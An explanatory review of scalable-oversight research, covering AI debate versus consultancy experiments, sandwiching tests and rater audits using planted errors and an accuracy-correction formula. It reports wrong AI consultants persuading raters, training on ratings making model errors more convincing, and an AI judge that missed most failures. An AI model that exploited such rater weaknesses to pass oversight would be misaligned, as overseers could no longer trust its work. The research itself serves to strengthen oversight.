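The earliest of these experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read stories of about 5,000 words and wrote arguments for right and wrong answers, with up to three quotations each. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the whole story, enough time to search it but not to read it. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

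The two arguments did not respond to each other, so the same group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The rebuttals did not help the 16 raters either. These raters were the better half of an initial 32, had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from raters completely. Their 19 participants, 12 of them student debaters, served as both debaters and raters, and in some sessions GPT-4 argued instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story but used only AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. A program marked which quotations were genuine, and the 21 raters knew to trust only those.

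| Experiment | What raters could see | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One round of arguments, 2022 | Story for 90 seconds | 63–70% |
| | Story and quotations | 72–74% |
| | Story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% |
| Arguments and rebuttals, 2022 | Story and quotations, up to 5 minutes | 75% |
| | The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 72% |
| Human debaters, 2023 | One adviser's case | 74% |
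| | A debate | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | One adviser's case | 80% |
| | A debate | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, 2024 | Question and answers only | 60% |
| | One adviser's case | 78% |
| | A debate | 88% |

(The ranges in the first three rows reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer.)

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every judgement that raters got wrong. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the rater could not get a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to reveal the decisive passage. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters could choose better quotations, but better consultants would make the decisive passage even harder to uncover. In tests with AI judges, accuracy did rise as debaters became more persuasive, and it fell as consultants became more persuasive.

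### Why the results differ

Raters in the 2022 experiments could search the story for a name or a phrase, and arguments took time they could have spent searching. Raters in the later experiments knew only what the advisers chose to tell them, so a single well-chosen quotation could settle the question.

Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations alone, whereas the later studies mainly compared it with an adviser who is wrong half of the time. Debate could beat that adviser even if the arguments add nothing to the quotations. Khan and colleagues found some evidence for this with AI judges, which were most accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate when they also saw the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments. Debate may therefore help mostly because each debater has a reason to find the evidence that the other leaves out. This would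 fit the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which selected quotations helped raters but the AI's verdicts misled them.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives a similar explanation for why one-sided advice is weak. Without an opponent, the judge doesn't learn how strong the other answer is, can't compare the arguments side by side, and is easier to exploit.

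GPT-4's debates did no better than its consultancies because GPT-4 was not a skilled adviser. It repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had appeared before, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Raters reached the right answer in 87% of sessions where a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, but in only 60% of those where a person did.

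The positive results all relied on certified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the rater couldn't tell. The debaters' only advantage was also that they had read something the raters hadn't. A model that reasons better than its rater may produce a correct argument that the rater can't follow even with all the evidence.

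### Debates about facts

More recent studies have tested debate on real-world claims, about which raters already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%).

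Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics also did better with debate, but the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

Consultancy does badly in these studies partly because the consultant is wrong so often. In Rahman and colleagues' results, pooled here, raters accepted about 84% of the correct positions that a consultant argued for and 63% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for a consultant who was right 90% of the time, raters would reach the right verdict in about 79% of cases, which is better than they did with debate. Consultancy and debate would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. Raters who always believed the 90% consultant would do better still, at 90%. The rates might not hold, since a model that is mistaken may argue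 differently from one told to defend a wrong position.

In practice, raters often know which answer the model prefers. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, talking to GPT-3.5 typically multiplied the odds people gave to its original answer by about five, but only by about three if they had first read arguments for both answers. Reading both sides made people more cautious about the model, with no sign that it made them less accurate when the model was right.

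*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human participants across five experiments. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each group started with a false belief about the general topic.

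Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below chance, so guessing at random the second time would also have raised its accuracy, to about 50%. The percentages imply roughly 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could also be chance.

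Another group read the same kind of debate before discussing it. After reading, the two debate groups together were right 61.3% of the time, which is better than chance but far below the 88% in the study by Khan and colleagues. The accuracy of the raters' majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and group discussion after the debate brought no further gain.

AI judges in the study could often answer correctly without a debate. When not instructed to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 79% afterwards, a drop that was just short of statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Both were more accurate before reading a debate than people were after reading one, so results on these topics provide little evidence about how debate would help a judge that can't answer the questions alone.

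A rater's confidence helps show which verdicts to trust, but the same level of confidence can go with different accuracy on different tasks. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 94% were right. Carro and colleagues applied the same threshold, on a slightly different scale, and 74% were right. In the human debates by Michael and colleagues, even verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell how accurate a "90% sure" verdict is likely to be on a new kind of task without testing raters on that task.

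### Sandwiching

Researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments only because they knew the answers. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a general plan for such tests. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, for example by questioning it or staging debates. When they believe they have succeeded, they stop and experts score the result. The non-experts' method has worked if their result comes close to what experts could have got from the same model.

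Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first such experiment in a simplified form. Non-experts chatted with an Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about long stories that participants had five minutes to consult.

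| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did best, though they fell short of experts. Each task had only four participants, after Bowman and colleagues removed one from each group for doing too well without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody could give them the right answers on a task beyond everyone's ability. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggested that some of the gain may also reflect what people already knew.

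The participants were also poor at knowing when they had succeeded. On the exam questions where their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right 81% of the time. People using this method on tasks that no expert can score would need to know when to stop, and relying on this confidence would often have led them to stop too early.

Later work applies the same design to longer tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes a software requirements document, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates it.

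Once a model outperforms even the experts, nobody can score the result. A developer can still test a method on tasks that experts can mark, but it may not work as well on harder ones. In the debate results, accuracy varied with the task. People were right 88% of the time about stories with certified quotations and 58% of the time about unfamiliar science.

Researchers can replace the expert with a source of truth that they hide from the raters. They might use mathematical proofs that a computer has already checked, programs with a secret set of tests, or forecasts about events that have since happened. These tasks can be as hard as the model can manage. But developers need raters least for such tasks, and a method that works on them could still fail on a research plan or a piece of legal advice.

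### Auditing the raters

A developer who can't score the model's work may still be able to measure the raters. In a rater audit, the developer first collects outputs that are known to be correct and makes wrong versions of some of them. The developer then mixes these test items in with the real outputs, without telling raters which are which. The share of correct test items that raters accept is t, and the share of planted errors that they accept is f, the false approval rate. Solving the approval equation for the share of real outputs that are correct gives

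estimated share correct = (approval rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose raters approve 82.5% of a model's outputs, and the audit shows that they approve 90% of correct outputs (t = 0.9) and 65% of flawed ones (f = 0.65). The estimated share of correct outputs is (0.825 − 0.65) / (0.9 − 0.65), or 70%, so the approval rate overstates the model's accuracy by 12.5 points.

But the formula requires the rate at which raters accept the model's own errors, and the audit measures only how often they accept planted ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, raters might accept only 40% of them. The same approval rate would then give an estimated accuracy of (0.825 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 85%. The developer would conclude that raters had been slightly too harsh, when they had missed most of the model's mistakes. Planted errors that are too easy to spot always push the estimate up, so an audit that uses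 them gives at best an upper limit on the model's accuracy.

According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the correction remains valid for AI judges when the share of correct answers differs between the test items and the real outputs. An audit could therefore contain as many wrong items as right ones, even if the model is usually right. This is less safe with human raters, because t and f may depend on how common errors are, as they seemed to for the radiologists who read mammograms.

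The results of one audit of raters may not apply to every model they rate, because t and f can differ from one model to the next, as t did in the biology example from Fiedler.

### What consultancy shows about false approval

A consultancy experiment is a kind of rater audit, because the researchers know when the consultant is wrong. A wrong consultant is a harder test than most planted errors, because it defends the mistake and answers questions about it.

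| Consultant | Correct positions accepted (t) | Wrong positions accepted (f) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on stories (2023) | about 88% | 40% | about 48 points |
| GPT-4, on stories (2023) | 74% | 13% | 61 points |
| GPT-4o, on COVID-19 claims (2025) | 84% | 63% | 21 points |

(The 88% assumes equal numbers of right and wrong human consultants. The last row pools the results for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the rater's first answer.)

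The raters in the first two rows came from the same group and judged the same kind of question, but they accepted wrong answers three times as often from people as from GPT-4. The false approval rate therefore depends on the source of the errors as well as the rater, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one source applies to another.

The last row shows how persuasive a wrong consultant can be on a subject people already have views about. Raters abandoned a correct first answer 51% of the time when GPT-4o argued against it. Some may have reasonably assumed that an AI with sources knew better than they did.

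### When the correction breaks down

Dividing by t − f magnifies every error in the measured rates. If p is the estimated share correct, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√( Vₐ + p²Vₜ + (1 − p)²V_f ) / (t − f)

where Vₐ, Vₜ and V_f are the squared standard errors of the approval rate, t and f. As t approaches f, the denominator approaches zero and the uncertainty grows without limit. The next table shows the effect when raters approve 82.5% of 500 real outputs and t is 0.9. It assumes an audit with 100 correct items and 100 planted errors.

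| Planted errors accepted (f) | Estimated share correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85% | 6 points |
| 60% | 75% | 10 points |
| 65% | 70% | 12 points |
| 70% | 62.5% | 15 points |
| 75% | 50% | 21 points |
| 80% | 25% | 35 points |

Between the last two rows, the estimate halves because raters accept five more of the 100 planted errors. If they accepted 85, the formula would return −50%, which is impossible. When t = f, the formula gives no estimate, and the calculation by Chen and colleagues excludes that case. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise states that the correction assumes a judge who does better than random guessing.

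A larger audit helps only up to a point. Rahman and colleagues ran more than 200 sessions with right consultants and more than 200 with wrong ones. If a developer used the rates from those sessions to correct the ratings of 500 outputs from a model that was right 70% of the time, the standard error would still be about 13 percentage points. The developer would do better to find raters who can tell right answers from wrong ones, or to give raters more time or evidence.

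The correction also fails when raters approve everything. If t is 100% and raters approve every answer, the correction estimates that all the answers are correct, whether f is 10% or 80%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although it detected only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a reported failure rate of zero puts no upper bound on the true rate unless people independently check some of the conversations.

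The same paper warns against measuring the rates at a different level from the ratings. Its figure of one in five was based on patterns of failure, while the judge's reported rate was based on single turns of conversation. Auditors could make the same mistake with raters if they planted errors in single paragraphs and then used the result to correct verdicts on whole reports.

### Making planted errors realistic

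Evaluators of language models mostly plant errors to catch careless raters. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, about one task in ten was such a check, usually made by pairing the wrong answer with an argument or quotations from a different question. The median worker got 88.9% of the checks right, but accuracy on real questions with arguments was about 70%, so the checks would have overstated raters' ability. The off-topic answers in *RSI Arena* were even easier to catch.

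The model itself is a more realistic source of errors, because its mistakes have its own style. The developer can run it on questions with an answer key, keep its right and wrong answers, and show both to raters without the key. But questions with a key may be easier to check than the work the developer cares about. And if the model has since been trained on ratings, its older errors will probably be too easy to spot, since such training made errors more convincing in the study by Wen and colleagues.

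When work has no answer key, someone has to insert the errors. Changing one number in a report is usually too crude, because the old number may still appear in a table or the conclusion, and a rater can notice the contradiction without knowing the subject. The writer should carry the mistake through everything that depends on it. Models can do this at scale, but a model told to be wrong won't necessarily be convincing. GPT-4 performed poorly as a wrong consultant, and Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Generating many versions and keeping the most persuasive helps, and in their tests it strengthened wrong consultants more than right ones.

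If the developer keeps only planted errors that have already fooled other raters, f will be higher than for the model's typical mistakes, and the estimate of the model's accuracy will be too low. One solution is to use both ordinary and selected errors. If raters accept 40% of the ordinary errors and 65% of the selected ones, the developer can report that between 70% and 85% of the outputs are probably correct. That range is valid only if the model's own errors fall between the two kinds in how hard they are to spot. An expert can check this by finding the real errors in a small sample of outputs and counting how many the raters had accepted.

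Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, or raters will start to look for them. A good audit therefore needs many ratings. If 2% of reports contain a planted error, raters have to judge 5,000 reports to see 100 planted errors, which takes 7,500 hours at 90 minutes per report. With 500 reports, there would be only ten planted errors, and the standard error of f alone would be about 15 points. A developer who can't run the larger audit could plant errors more often, but raters would then probably be more alert than usual, which again makes the model look better than it is.
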